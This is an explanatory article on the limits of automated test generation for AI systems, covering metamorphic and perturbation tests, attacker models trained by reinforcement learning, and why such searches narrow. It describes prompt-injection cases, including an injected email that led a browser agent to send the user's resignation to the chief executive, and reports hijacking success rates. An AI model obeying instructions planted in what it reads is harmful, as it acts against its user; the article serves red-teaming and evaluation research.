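# Limits of automated test generation for AI systems, and the role of reserved human and external tests

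## Test cases, generators and scorers

Automated test generation means using a program to write the inputs for testing a system. For AI systems, that program is often a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers use the method because it finds more failures than people can find by hand. Its limits are easy to miss because a long list of passed tests looks the same whether the tests were broad or all of one kind. Developers and outside organizations therefore also run tests that don't involve the generating program. These include sets of test cases held back until a release decision and attacks on the system by people inside or outside the company.

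Automated test generation is older than language models. Engineers studied random inputs for hardware in the early 1970s, and Duran and Ntafos examined random testing of software in 1984. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) looked back on the studies that followed and called random inputs "a surprisingly good competitor" to inputs that testers choose deliberately, though seldom a better one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for another, a chatbot, and used a separate classifier to judge the answers.

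### The parts of a test

The target is the system under test. For an assistant that reads a user's email and can send replies, the target is the whole assistant, including its language model, its developer's standing instructions, and its mail tools. Replacing the model or adding access to the address book creates a new target, and the old results may not apply to it.

A test case is an input or scenario together with a rule for deciding whether the response is a failure. One case for the email assistant might consist of an inbox with six messages, a request from the user to answer the unread ones, and the rule that the assistant fails if it sends anything to an address outside those conversations. Without the rule, somebody would still have to interpret the assistant's behaviour. A long exchange can also be one test case. Frankl and colleagues treat a sequence of inputs from a fixed starting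 state as a single input, and a tester can do the same with a twenty-message thread by resetting the inbox each time. They also assume that the same input always gives the same result, but language models' replies vary from run to run.

The generator is the program or model that writes test cases. The scorer is whatever applies the rule: a few lines of code, another model, or a person. Software engineers call the scorer an oracle, and the "oracle problem" arises when nobody can readily say what the correct output would have been. Code can check whether a message went to a forbidden address. Judging whether a reply is rude, or promises something the user would never agree to, takes a person or a trained classifier, and both make mistakes. Perez and colleagues used a classifier for offensive replies and simple pattern-matching for phone numbers. They regard missed failures as worse than false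 alarms. Reviewing a false alarm takes some time, but a missed failure never appears in the results.

A failure class is a group of failures that share a cause and are counted as one. For example, if an assistant obeys instructions that it finds inside forwarded messages, a generator could write ten thousand emails that exploit this weakness, and the log would show ten thousand failures that all belong to one class. Frankl and colleagues use a similar concept, the "failure region", which is the set of failing inputs that one change to the program fixes. They chose it because "a fault" has no unique definition, since two teams can repair the same program differently and so report different faults. The boundaries are even less clear with a language model, because a round of retraining can change many behaviours at once. A count of failure classes therefore means little unless the tester also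 states the rule for grouping them.

The last part is the use distribution, the mix of inputs that the target will receive in real use. For the email assistant, this is mostly meeting times, invoices and newsletters, with a small share of hostile mail. The generator produces a different mix, usually by design.

### Three families of generator

Perturbation makes small edits, such as typos, synonyms or a different sender's name, to inputs whose correct handling is already known. If the assistant rightly declined to forward a payslip to a stranger, it should still decline when the request contains two spelling mistakes. Even trivial edits can matter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which putting harmful requests into the past tense got round a model's safety training. The method needs a stock of cases with trusted verdicts, and the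 tests it produces stay close to those cases. It also cannot detect when an edit has changed the right answer. If changing one character moves a meeting from three o'clock to eight o'clock, a correct reply will fail when scored against the old verdict.

Metamorphic testing does not need a trusted verdict. It relies on a metamorphic relation, a statement of how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, when an assistant replies to a landlord's email, adding an unrelated newsletter to the inbox should not change the substance of the reply, and moving the proposed visit by a week should move the date in the reply by a week. Both relations can be checked even if, as is perhaps the case, nobody can write down the one correct reply. According to *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021), the method's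 premise is that relations between outputs are usually easier to predict than the outputs themselves. The method has already been used in machine learning. Sun and Zhou tested translation services with neither a reference translation nor a human assessor, in work reviewed by *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020). *Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022) cites six relations from Murphy and colleagues and real bugs in three machine-learning tools. However, supplying the relations is slow and costly work for people. The comparison also cannot show whether an output is correct. If the assistant quotes the landlord the same wrong rent both times, the relation holds and the test passes. A broken relation may also be a false alarm.

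Adversarial search looks for failing inputs directly. A program proposes an input, runs it on the target and uses the score to choose the next input. A language model in this role is called an attacker model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one whose target, a browser agent, did much the same work as the email assistant. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that they become more frequent. The attacker could also try an attack in a simulator before committing to it, and the simulator returned a full trace of the agent's behaviour. One resulting attack was an email to the user containing a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker places in material the model will process. When the user later requested an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation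 to the chief executive. This kind of search needs many runs of the target and a scorer fast enough to keep up. It does not show whether a high score reflects a real failure or a flaw in the scorer, or whether such an input would occur in practice. Training also tends to narrow the attacker to a few patterns that work.

### What automation buys, and where it falls short

The clearest gain from automated generation is volume. Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions, and their classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. The human-written collection they used for comparison held 2,598 opening questions. Automated generation is also faster and cheaper, since writing a new instruction for the generator typically took them a few minutes. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), about a later attacker model of that name, adds that human exercises cannot produce enough varied attacks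 to train a model on, a reason for automation that has little to do with measurement.

Repeatability is a more limited benefit. A developer can run the same generated cases on every new version of the email assistant, which is hard to arrange with human testers. The results still vary because the assistant's replies vary. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a success rate from one session may not reproduce in the next, and they suggest repeated runs to get a rough estimate.

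Despite these gains, generators have two weaknesses. The first is that a generator covers only what its design lets it reach. If it writes single emails in English, it will never expose a failure that depends on a calendar invitation or on the third message of a thread in Hindi, however many emails it writes. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) traces one such gap to the lists of harm categories that steer many generators, which are often too coarse to include infrequent edge cases. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes another, the "threat-model coverage gap", between the population that testers had in mind and the population that actually uses the system. It argues that the harms missed this way are concentrated in non-English languages and non-Western settings. It draws on cryptography and clinical medicine, where the remedy came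 from evaluators outside the original community rather than from sharper versions of the existing tests. This is an argument from analogy, but the mechanism is believable because people who share a blind spot will build it into the generator as well.

Perez and colleagues' experiments show how much results depend on the design of the test. When they changed a one-line instruction so that the generator wrote questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number. The same procedure for home addresses produced one match, an apparently invented address, and they concluded that the risk was low. I would apply that conclusion only to the questions their generator wrote and the address formats their pattern could match.

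 Their own general rule is just as cautious: a run without failures is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

The other weakness is that a developer can train against a known generator. The target then improves on that generator's output but may not improve on anything else. OpenAI used GPT‑Red's attacks in training GPT‑5.6, and GPT‑5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. This is a good result for the defence, but it doesn't measure how the model would fare against a different attacker.

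### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Frankl and colleagues distinguish two goals of testing. In "debug testing", testers look for failures so that developers can fix them. In "operational testing", testers sample from the distribution of inputs the program receives in use and estimate its reliability from the failures that occur.

Let Q(x) be the probability that real use presents input x, G(x) the probability that the generator writes it, and f(x) the probability that the target fails on it. Users meet failures at the rate Σ Q(x)f(x), while the tester records them at the rate Σ G(x)f(x). A generator built to find failures makes G(x) large wherever f(x) is large, which moves the second rate away from the first. In principle, a statistician could correct for this by weighting each result by Q(x)/G(x), but that requires knowing both distributions and having a generator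 that can produce every input users might send. Neither requirement is met for free text.

Suppose the email assistant mishandles one ordinary email in a thousand because it confuses the people in a forwarded thread, and one in ten million because of an odd formatting quirk. A search records the quirk 900 times and the thread problem 10 times. Fixing the quirk removes 99% of the recorded failures but only about 0.01% of those users would meet. Frankl and colleagues found in their models that the technique that finds the most failures may leave the program less reliable than another technique would, because the failures it finds are trivial.

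Sampling from real use has the opposite defect, because it can miss rare failures. If the assistant fails on one email in 10,000, a tester who draws 10,000 emails at random still has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. This matters a great deal if the failure is sending a client's contract to a stranger. Frankl and colleagues weigh failures only by their frequency, not by their consequences. Hostile users further weaken the case for operational testing, since an attacker who learns of the formatting quirk will send it deliberately, however rare it was before. The argument Frankl and colleagues make still holds for ordinary mistakes.

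An attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The agent worked through simulated office tasks, and some of the data it read contained planted instructions. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If every scenario had the same 57% chance of success on each attempt, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

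Attack success rate can thus mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. OpenAI uses both measures for its attacker, GPT‑Red, which succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT‑5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The 0.05% reported for GPT‑5.6 Sol is the share of individual injections that succeeded. The 84% and 0.05% figures differ in target, unit and type of injection, so the gap between them does not measure how much the models improved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on similarly loose comparisons.

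### Static, adaptive, reserved, human and external tests

Static tests are fixed beforehand, while adaptive tests are revised in response to what the target does. In CAISI's experiment, the strongest attack already in the test suite succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest one that a red team developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. Static tests remain useful for comparing versions of the email assistant, but they are a poor measure of how well it resists an attacker who can study it first.

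A test can also be reserved, human or external. These three properties are often discussed together, but each can occur alone. Reserved tests stay out of training, tuning and generator design, and developers use them only for a few planned measurements. Human tests come from people. A red team is a group of people, with or without tools, assigned to find ways the target fails, though Bengio and colleagues also apply the term to automated systems. An external tester does not work for the developer and controls at least part of what gets tested or published. Five possible tests of the email assistant show how the properties combine.

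| Test | Static or adaptive | Reserved | Human-written | External |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 generated inboxes, locked away until release | Static | Yes | No | No |
| The developer's old collection of hand-written emails, run on every version | Static | No | Yes | No |
| Employees attacking the assistant for a week | Adaptive | No | Yes | No |
| A university running a published attacker model and reporting what it finds | Adaptive | No | No | Yes |
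| An outside laboratory's secret set of hand-written emails, used once | Static | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A real exercise can combine different kinds of parts. In CAISI's experiment, external testers adapted their attacks to the model. They developed the attacks on a random portion of the user tasks and measured success on the rest. Measuring on tasks that weren't used in development guards against attacks that work only on the examples that shaped them.

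In a public contest, people write the tests and adapt them to how the system responds, but no test set is held in reserve. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes one in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. People can evidently produce tests in large numbers too. The contest established that each model could fail, which is the kind of finding used for debugging. Estimating how often an ordinary user's agent would fail requires a sample of ordinary use.

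## Writing perturbation and metamorphic tests

Perturbation and metamorphic tests are the easiest generated tests to set up, because they start from inputs the tester already has and need no attacker model. Suppose the email assistant gives each incoming message an urgency score between 0 and 1 and sorts the inbox by it. A tester can check the scoring even though nobody has written down the correct score for any message.

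### One test from start to finish

The tester first chooses source inputs, the unaltered messages that the tests are based on. Real messages are better than invented ones because every test will resemble its source. One example of a source input is "The boiler in the Leeds flat is leaking. When can someone come?"

Before looking at any output, the tester states that moving the flat to another city should not change its urgency score, and sets a tolerance of 0.1. A short program replaces "Leeds" with "Bristol", and the assistant scores both versions under the same settings. It gives the first 0.91 and the second 0.62, so the program logs a violation. Once enough violations have accumulated, a person reads a random sample to see how many are real failures.

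In symbols, let x be the source input, T the transformation and f(x) the target's output. A metamorphic relation is the requirement that

R(f(x), f(T(x))) is true for every x in D,

where R is the required relation between the two outputs and D is the set of inputs on which the transformation does what the tester intended. For the change of city, R is |f(x) − f(T(x))| ≤ 0.1. This is an invariance relation, because the output should stay the same.

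A directional relation specifies which way the output may move. If T adds the sentence "Water is now coming through the ceiling", the urgency should not fall, so R becomes f(T(x)) ≥ f(x) − 0.1. A drop from 0.91 to 0.74 violates R, while a rise to 0.97 does not.

The set D is easy to forget. If the user lives in Leeds and the source message is a flood warning for Leeds, changing the location to Bristol should lower the urgency. The source message lies outside D, so a violation reported on it is a false alarm.

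*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) uses a more general definition, in which a relation among any number of inputs implies a relation among their outputs. This allows tests on three texts at once. For example, if a model labels sentence A as implying B and B as implying C, it should not label A as contradicting C. In the paper's tests, the task instructions stay the same across runs, so only the text under examination changes.

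### Testing without labelled answers

The tester didn't need the correct urgency score for the boiler message. A labelled test set needs one human judgement per input, whereas a person writes a relation once and a program can apply it to any number of messages. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives this as the main reason to use the method, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998. He adds that for open-ended tasks, human labellers may not agree on what a correct answer is.

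In *LLMORPH*, for example, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) gave GPT-4o a sentence stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. They asked which geological features glaciers form, and told it to reply "unknown" if the sentence did not contain the answer. It replied "unknown". After a program inserted some extra spaces, it replied "cirque". Extra spaces cannot change the right answer, so at least one reply was wrong, and the program could detect this without identifying which one.

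The method cannot detect an error that appears in the answers to both versions, such as quoting the landlord the same wrong rent twice. Cho and colleagues could measure how often such errors pass because their datasets included correct answers. In about 27% of their test groups, each consisting of a source input and its altered version, the relation held even though the answer to the source input was wrong. The table splits the wrong answers by task, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

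| Task | Source answer wrong, relation held (share of all groups) | Source answer wrong, relation violated (share of all groups) | Wrong source answers missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference: does one sentence follow from another? | 23% | 6% | about 79% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 21% | 3% | about 88% |
| Naming the relation between two things in a text | 57% | 30% | about 66% |
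| Rating how positive a text is | 13% | 5% | about 72% |

The rows for questions and for naming relations are rough because a program had to judge whether two free-text answers meant the same thing. The inference row is more reliable because each answer is one of three fixed words, but the metamorphic relations still missed about four in five wrong answers there. A high pass rate on a metamorphic suite is therefore weak evidence that the target is right, though it is better evidence that the target is consistent.

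Conversely, about 11% of groups violated the relation even though the source answer was correct. Some of these were false alarms. In the rest, the target failed on the altered text, a failure that the labelled dataset alone would not have revealed.

### The largest study of language models

Cho and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and found 1,024 papers. From the 44 that stated their relations explicitly, they collected 191 relations covering 24 language tasks. They implemented 36 of these in a tool called LLMorph and applied them to the four tasks in the table, with 1,000 source inputs per task. They used ordinary code for simple changes, such as swapping characters, and a language model, Hermes 2, for harder ones, such as paraphrasing. Free-text answers were scored by a small model that rates the similarity of two texts. The researchers set its thresholds to keep 75% of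 the real failures in a trial sample, accepting that it would miss some.

They ran 561,267 test groups on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Hermes 2 itself. On average, 18% violated the metamorphic relation being tested: 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes 2. Failure rates varied far more between relations than between models, ranging from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. The 80% rate came from swapping the two items in a one-way relationship, such as an author and a book, which should reverse the answer.

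All three models are now old. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, and the researchers recommended repeating the work on models trained to reason at length. The 18% is therefore not a good estimate for a current model. The findings on false alarms probably carry over better, because false alarms come mostly from the transformations and the comparison of outputs, and the share of false alarms was similar for all three models.

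Three of the researchers measured that share by checking a sample of violations by hand. They took three from each combination of model, task and relation, 967 in all (elsewhere the paper gives 937), and judged 62% to be real failures. The LLMorph tool paper reports false-positive rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause of false positives was a transformation that changed the meaning too much or too little. For example, one program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile, so a reader would have to guess what the question was. The scorer caused many of the other false positives. It failed to match two differently worded replies that both meant "I don't know", and it treated "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when both correctly described Charles II's relation to Charles I.

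The 62% is an average that weights each combination equally, so it isn't the share of real failures in the whole log, where relations that fail often contribute far more entries. The extremes of the 0% to 70% range are also uncertain. Checking three violations per combination gives about nine for each pairing of relation and task, and finding no false positives in nine checks is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of around 30%.

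Because language models' replies vary from run to run, the researchers also reran each of the 99,099 failed groups nine times. Counting the first run, 28% failed all ten times, 62% failed at least six times, and the other 38% failed five times or fewer. The researchers conclude that unstable replies are not a major concern. That seems fair for an average over half a million groups, but a tester who files a bug report after a single violation will often be unable to reproduce it. The researchers did not rerun the groups that had passed, so the failures that a single run missed remain uncounted.

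Repeat runs do not separate real failures from false alarms. Among the violations that people judged by hand, 21% of the real failures recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad transformation. This is because a good model will give a different answer every time if the altered question means something different.

### How many of the violations are real

A log with 1,000 violations and a false-positive rate of 40% contains 600 real failures and 400 false alarms. The tester doesn't know the 40% in advance and has to estimate it. Suppose she draws 100 violations at random, reads them and judges 60 to be real. The usual 95% interval for the real share is

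0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096,

or about 50% to 70%. The log therefore holds somewhere between 500 and 700 real failures. Reading 400 instead of 100 would roughly halve the width of that range.

A hundred checks are enough to show that the log is neither mostly noise nor mostly sound, but too few to compare relations. Spread over ten relations, they allow ten checks each, and six real failures out of ten give an interval from about 31% to 83%. Because false-positive rates differ widely between relations, a tester who wants to know which ones to drop should sample each relation separately. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for a checker who misjudges cases or a sample taken from the top of the log, where one relation may fill the first few hundred lines.

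Nor are 600 real violations 600 separate problems, since hundreds of them may belong to one failure class.

The share of false alarms tends to grow as the target improves. If the study's averages are right, 1,000 tests produce 180 violations, of which about 112 are real and 68 false. If a newer model makes a fifth as many real errors on the same tests, most of the false alarms will remain, because "apitpul" is as unclear as before. The tester then gets around 90 violations, of which only 22 are real, and spends three-quarters of the reading time on false alarms. A suite that was worth checking by hand in 2024 may not be worth it now unless somebody first repairs the transformations.

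False alarms do less harm when the tester only compares versions of the same target, because a bad transformation adds roughly the same number of false failures to each version's total. Terragni recommends that teams start with five to ten relations specific to their system, run them whenever the model or its instructions change, and track changes in the failure rate. A jump from 12% to 19% after an update deserves attention even if nobody knows how many of the earlier failures were real.

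### How these suites become narrow

A suite contains only the relations that somebody thought of. The clearest evidence on this comes from CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems, which *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced before chatbots were common. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test: simple cases with known answers, invariance tests and directional tests. Templates with interchangeable words then turn each idea into hundreds of cases.

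The grid exposed basic failures in commercial systems that rate the sentiment of text. Google's system changed its rating in 20.8% of cases when testers changed the place named in a tweet to an airline. It also rated 34.6% of tweets as more positive after testers added an insult such as "You are lame." Ribeiro and colleagues then spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a similar product, which had already been through many rounds of testing and customer complaints. The team thought of around 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about. Some of the team's ideas, such as testing whether the system could read the sentiment in a hashtag like "#IHateYou", were new to Ribeiro and colleagues.

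Their user study separates the effect of having ideas for tests from the effect of writing more tests. They gave 18 people two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. A third worked unaided, a third received the list of capabilities, and a third received both the list and the templates.

| Average per person | Unaided | List of capabilities | List and templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
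| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came with the list. The templates multiplied the cases per test by 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference well within the spread between participants. With six people per group, this is only suggestive, and the participants wrote only tests with known answers, not metamorphic ones. Still, the result fits a general problem with generated tests, which is that more cases of a kind the tester already has add little. The extra cases did have some value, since Ribeiro and colleagues found that some people missed bugs because the cases within a test were too similar.

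Even a large catalogue can be lopsided. Of the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected, 32 concern sentiment, and 20 of those come from a single paper. The most common requirement by far is that the output stay the same.

These tests are also narrow because altered inputs stay close to their sources. Testers make small changes because these are unlikely to alter the right answer. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes how programs that adjust pixels to test image classifiers can stay near the starting images and leave much of the valid input space untested.

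Larger changes test inputs further from the original, but more often produce inputs that are invalid or have the wrong expected answer. Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on three tasks (handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and everyday objects) and asked 220 people to judge the images. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels. Automated validity checkers accepted 84% of the images. But valid images did not always keep the label the generator assumed, and on average only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed the original digit. One generator altered images through a compressed representation instead of pixel by pixel. People judged 90% of its house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. For example, when a "5" had become a "1" and the classifier labelled it as something other than a 5, the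 generator recorded a failure.

Automated filters did not solve this. Their verdicts matched human judgments 78% of the time overall, but for images of everyday objects, they passed everything from one generator, while people accepted only 60%. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, because the two assessors of each generated house number agreed on its validity only 68% to 76% of the time, depending on the generator.

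Newer generators have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) reports that diffusion models, the type behind many current image generators, produced up to 80% more valid images with the right label than simpler models did on complex tasks. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted 11 of 25 generated digits when the generator ran unrestricted, and 80% at the best setting of a control that keeps it closer to typical images. The sample is tiny, but one would expect a generator kept close to typical images to produce more acceptable images and fewer unusual ones.

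For text, the subtler danger is a change that keeps the question valid but makes it harder. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from a public test set into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The templates also computed the new answers, so these were perturbation tests with known answers. People checked the questions more carefully than in most such work, reviewing ten versions of every template and looking again at any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, possibly because some had seen the originals in training. Scores fell by about eight percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and hardly at all for GPT-4o.

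Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, but the evidence for that has since weakened. They concede that the drops are not significant under a different statistical test, which other researchers consider the right one. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines 20 models and finds a significant effect in only eight. It also finds that the transformed versions tended to contain larger numbers, which explains part or all of the decline for several models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked that arithmetic was not the cause, so even careful authors can miss unintended changes introduced by a transformation.

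Their other experiment, which added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't, produced much larger effects. In one problem, the clause said that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small, and several models subtracted the five. Phi-3-mini fell from 81% correct on the ordinary variants to 18%, and o1-preview, the strongest model tested, fell from 93% to 77%.

Later work suggests that the strongest models now cope with most harmless changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to mathematics problems and reports average losses of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did much worse, and some fell to zero on certain text distortions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven families of change, at increasing strength, to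 the 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. The stronger models were largely unaffected by changes of format and wording, but they still failed when the change made the problem impossible and the right response was to point that out.

This is a reason for testers of strong current models to write fewer relations in which the answer should stay the same and more in which it has to change. The older models in the LLMorph study already showed a similar pattern. Adding spaces produced violations in 12% of groups, adding a negation in 27%, and removing the key words in 39%. Relations that require a change need more checking by hand, because the same answer may still be right if the edit was too slight to matter.

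## Searching for failures with an attacker model, and why the search narrows

An adversarial search uses each of the target's responses to choose the next test, while a perturbation or metamorphic suite runs the same tests regardless of the responses. The search can therefore move far from the tester's starting inputs, but it can also settle on one kind of input and stop trying others.

### The search loop

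Suppose a tester wants to know whether a stranger's email can make the email assistant forward private documents. The search repeats four steps.

1. Propose: the generator writes a batch of, say, 100 emails.
2. Score: a fresh copy of the assistant handles each email, and the scorer records 1 if a document reached an outside address and 0 if not.
3. Select: the program keeps the emails with the best scores.
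4. Update: the program changes the generator so that its next batch resembles the emails it kept.

If every email in a batch scores 0, the program has no basis for choosing among them, so testers often use a graded score that gives partial credit if the assistant opens the document but doesn't send it.

The main forms of search differ in the update step. Random search has no update step, so early results cannot narrow it, but it is slow when failures are rare. Evolutionary search makes small changes to the emails it kept, or splices two of them together. Gradient-based search needs access to the target's internal parameters, which it uses to work out which characters to change, and it often produces gibberish.

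A prompted attacker model receives instructions and examples of earlier attempts, then writes new attempts. Only its prompt changes between rounds. Perez and colleagues put five earlier questions in each prompt, sampling them with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r was a classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and T was 0.1. A question that scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be sampled as one that scored 0.1. The new questions drew more offensive replies and stayed about as varied as before, perhaps because the examples kept changing while the model stayed the same.

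Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes several attacks for the same goal, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Their best attacker held conversations of up to five turns with GPT-4.1 and succeeded on about 90% of harmful goals, compared with about 60% for the same model before training. Removing a model's tendency to refuse was not enough to make it a good attacker, and one such model succeeded on only 14% of goals.

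Engineers use the same loop, called adaptive stress testing, to test aircraft and vehicles. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes it, a program chooses disturbances, a simulator runs the system, and the reward depends on whether a failure occurred and how likely the disturbances were. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used the method to search for near mid-air collisions involving prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars, and *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) added the severity of the failure to the reward.

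Likelihood matters because a search can almost always reach some failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. Their method searches for the most likely route to a failure, using a probability model of the disturbances. Testers of the email assistant have no comparable model of the emails its users will receive. Even in aviation, a search designed to find the single most likely failure can miss the second most likely one.

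### Why the best attacker is a narrow one

Developers who train an attacker usually penalise it for moving away from the starting model. The penalty keeps the text fluent and discourages the attacker from repeating one successful input. Let p0(x) be the probability that the starting model writes input x, p(x) the probability that the trained attacker writes it, and r(x) the average score that x earns. Training then tries to maximise

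Σ p(x)r(x) − β Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p0(x)).

The first sum is the attacker's average score. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the attacker has moved from the starting model, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one input to another cannot raise the total. This means that r(x) − β log(p(x)/p0(x)) must have the same value for every input. Solving for p(x) gives

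p(x) = p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best attacker therefore writes x in proportion to p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β), and the exponential turns modest differences in success into enormous differences in frequency.

Suppose the starting model writes two families of attack on the email assistant equally often. Family A succeeds 90% of the time and family B 60% of the time. After training, A is exp((0.9 − 0.6)/β) times as common as B. At β = 0.05, this ratio is e^6, or about 403.

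| Penalty weight β | A's frequency relative to B's | B's share of output | Average success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 4.7% | 88.6% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 0.25% | 89.9% |

Before training, 10,000 emails would include 5,000 from family B, and 3,000 of those would succeed. After training at β = 0.05, the same number of emails would include about 25 from family B, of which 15 would succeed. The assistant is just as vulnerable to family B, but the tester now rarely generates emails from it. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 adds only 1.3 percentage points to the success rate while cutting B's share by a factor of 19.

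A strong penalty preserves the variety of the starting model, including its gaps. Suppose a third family always succeeds, but the starting model writes it only once for every million emails from family A. At β = 0.05, the best attacker would write it about seven times for every million from family A. At β = 0.005, the same formula makes it 485 times as common as A, but training can reach that ratio only if the attacker writes such an email during training and is rewarded for it.

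### Early successes crowd out untried families

The formula assumes that the training process uses the true average score of every input. A real search has to estimate these scores from a limited number of attempts. If a family makes up one in 1,000 of the starting model's emails, a batch of 1,536 has a 21% chance of containing none. If one appears but happens to fail, training makes the family rarer still. Meanwhile, each update gives the successful families a larger share of the next batch.

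Even when families work equally well, chance can shift their proportions. Under the formula, the proportions would stay the same, but in practice the family that succeeds first gets more attempts, which lead to more successes.

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a system that chooses among seven families of attack. The system first divides 200 attempts evenly among the families, then a planning program allocates another 200. Against the model Llama 3.1 8B, a planner that favoured families with good records used 121 of its 200 attempts on attacks based on code completion and none on attacks based on role play. Yet role play worked about as well as code completion when a different planner gave every family an equal turn, succeeding in 25 of 28 attempts compared with 24 of 28.

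Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first planner did the reverse, using role play in 198 of its 200 attempts. According to the team's own judge model, 70.5% of its attempts succeeded. A planner with a bonus for less-tried families made 64 attempts with families other than role play, and its success rate was only five percentage points lower. In the two of those families it used most, about half of its attempts succeeded.

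### The first clear case in language models

Perez and colleagues saw this narrowing in 2022. When they used reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty they tried, the share of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". A typical question was "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

The generator had already written questions about becoming invisible before training, and training made it write many more, much as the formula predicts. The failure was real, because the chatbot tended to go along with questions that invited it to imagine misbehaving. But hundreds of questions about invisibility probably show something closer to one class of failure than to hundreds.

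The strength of the penalty made a large difference. Perez and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the penalty and the usual training loss, and a penalty weight of 0.3 produced the "invisible" result. At 0.4, the questions were about as varied and effective as those in a collection written by paid human adversaries. They measured variety by the overlap in wording between questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the questions differed in their ideas or only in their phrasing.

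Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attacker with a newer method and several scores at once, but it also settled on a narrow set of framings. They tried two remedies that encourage variety in the choice of each word. One helped slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the variety of wording stable but didn't change the dominant strategy, because an attacker can phrase the same idea in many ways. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

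### Measuring the loss of variety

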